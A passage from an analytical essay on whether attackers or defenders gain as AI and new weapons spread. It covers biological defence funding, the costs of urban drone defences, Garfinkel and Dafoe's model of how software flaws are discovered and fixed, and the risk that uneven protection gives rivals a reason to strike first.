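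Governments have not funded biological defences steadily. Parthemore and Weber complained in 2021 that the Pentagon had proposed cutting its main programme for reducing biological threats abroad by nearly 45 percent. In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, the type developed fastest against COVID-19. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. Defences would probably wear down a biological threat more slowly than one based on a software flaw, mainly because defenders are not trying very hard.

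### Stopping drones over a city

Ukraine's drone defences have improved quickly and stop most of the long-range drones that Russia launches, but each kind of defence has a weakness that matters more over a city.

| Defence | Rough cost | Main limits over a city |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Low for each drone stopped | Useless against drones that steer themselves or trail a cable |
| Interceptor missiles | Up to several million dollars each | Cost far more than most drones |
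| Interceptor drones | A few thousand dollars each | Have to find small targets among buildings |
| Lasers | About £10 a shot, plus the system itself | Need a clear view, and usually hit one target at a time |
| High-power microwaves | About $16 million for each early American system | Short range, and walls weaken the pulse |
| Nets | Cheap for a single road | Impractical over a whole city, and drones can get through a gap |

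Jamming was Ukraine's most important defence until both sides adapted. Some pilots now steer their drones through a thin optical fibre up to 40 kilometres long, which leaves no radio signal to jam. Choussat sees these drones as a preview of fully autonomous ones. He adds that radar struggles to tell a small drone from a bird.

Lasers and microwaves should cost much less per shot than missiles. Britain puts the cost of firing its DragonFire laser at £10 a shot, though that covers little more than electricity. In November 2025 the government signed a £316 million contract to put the weapon on warships, and Israel's army received its first Iron Beam laser the following month. In an August 2025 demonstration in Indiana, a microwave weapon from the American company Epirus disabled 49 drones at once. That is the most promising result against swarms, but the test range had no buildings in the way.

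The cost of covering a whole country is the larger problem. Suppose a microwave system can protect everything within two kilometres, an area of about 12.6 square kilometres. A city of 800 square kilometres would need at least 64 systems, costing about $1 billion. Covering all the urban land in the United States, about 270,000 square kilometres, would take more than 21,000 systems and about $350 billion. Overlapping coverage and tall buildings would raise the number needed, and mass production would lower the price.

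A rich state could pay to defend its population against drones over a decade, but an enemy would see the defences being built and could plan around them. The state could also defend its air bases and power stations for much less. Drone threats against military targets would therefore probably weaken sooner than threats against people.

### Attack first, defence later

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue that when both sides keep investing more, the attacker often benefits at first and the defender later. They compare defence to a wall along a border. An attacker can walk around a wall that covers half the border, so finishing the wall makes it much more than twice as valuable.

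Their model of software works the same way. Suppose that a system has *N* flaws, that the attacker finds *A* of them and the defender *D*, and that each side finds its flaws at random. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed, so on average it has

*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that a flaw is harmless once the defender finds it. In the last column of the table, the defender instead fixes only half of the flaws it finds before the attacker can use them.

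| Flaws each side finds, out of 100 | Usable by the attacker if the defender fixes all it finds | Usable if the defender fixes half |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90 | 9 | 49.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 |

If the defender fixes every flaw it finds, the attacker has the most usable flaws when each side finds half of all flaws, and none when both sides find them all. If the defender fixes half or fewer of the flaws it finds, the attacker is never worse off when both sides get better at searching. Slow repairs could therefore postpone the defender's advantage indefinitely, which makes the 2026 backlog of unrepaired flaws more important than the number of flaws that AI finds.

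The model also assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that automated tools might find many of the same flaws, which would help the defender, although in the Windows study models often missed flaws that others found. The model also assumes that no new flaws are introduced, but developers write new ones every day, which helps the attacker.

*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) describes the opposite sequence. In its model, the defender may start with the advantage, but whenever the defender adds to its own AI, the attacker's next investment becomes more effective. Neither model is based on measurements of real conflicts, so they are more useful for showing what to measure, such as the share of known flaws that defenders fix in time.

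Defence against missiles may never gain the advantage, even as both sides build more weapons. If each interceptor has a 90 percent chance of stopping a missile, about ten missiles get through when 100 interceptors face 100 missiles, and about 100 get through when 1,000 face 1,000. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a defender could fill the sky with interceptors, because the interceptors would get in each other's way. Missile threats to power stations and factories should therefore last, as nuclear threats have.

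Defensive drones might do better, since they can hover, coordinate and attack several targets in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe call it "plausible but far from certain" that such drones could saturate the air around whatever they are protecting. But the two writers had in mind something like a group of warships, and a city is much larger and has people throughout.

### When one side becomes safe first

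Defenders have to protect every point that matters, because an attacker can choose the weakest one. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) notes that the outcome for software depends on defenders investing, which leading technology companies do and many other organisations do not. In three weeks, companies used another Claude model to fix more than 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own code, while volunteers struggled to keep up. An attacker that could no longer break into a large bank might still get into a small water company.

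Protection may also arrive unevenly between countries. Suppose two states can each do the other 100 units of damage, and one will soon have defences that reduce its losses to 10. Its rival might see a 40 percent chance of being attacked once those defences are ready, an expected loss of 40 units. If striking now would bring retaliation that does only 30 units of damage, the rival has a reason to strike before the defences weaken its threat. The state building the defences may want only safety but be unable to prove it.

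A nuclear case suggests that alarm does not always lead to war. In March 1983 President Reagan announced research into a shield against ballistic missiles, and the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov called it an attempt to disarm the Soviet Union. Moscow did not attack. It had thousands of missiles and years to prepare countermeasures, and the United States never built the shield. But the plan obstructed disarmament. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev came close to agreeing to give up all their nuclear weapons, and failed largely because Gorbachev wanted to confine research on the shield to the laboratory. Reagan offered to share the shield, but Gorbachev did not believe he would.

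Software defences could leave a rival less time to adjust than a missile shield did. If one state used AI to clean up its networks within months, its rival's hidden access to them would lose value every day. Under Axelrod and Iliev's rule, the rival would then have reason to use that access in smaller and smaller disputes. Such a sudden change is unlikely for now because repairs are slow.

The most capable models could still give one side a head start. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners before any general release, and planned to bring in more with the help of the US and allied governments. China could reasonably conclude that its rivals would become safer first. But the lead may be short. Lbath and colleagues found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, caught up within months in finding flaws and confirming that they were real.

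Some protection also spreads without either country having to trust the other to share it. American and Chinese companies rely on much of the same open-source software, so a published fix helps both countries. Each government could still keep fixes to its military and industrial systems secret, and its rival would then have to guess how far it could still attack them.
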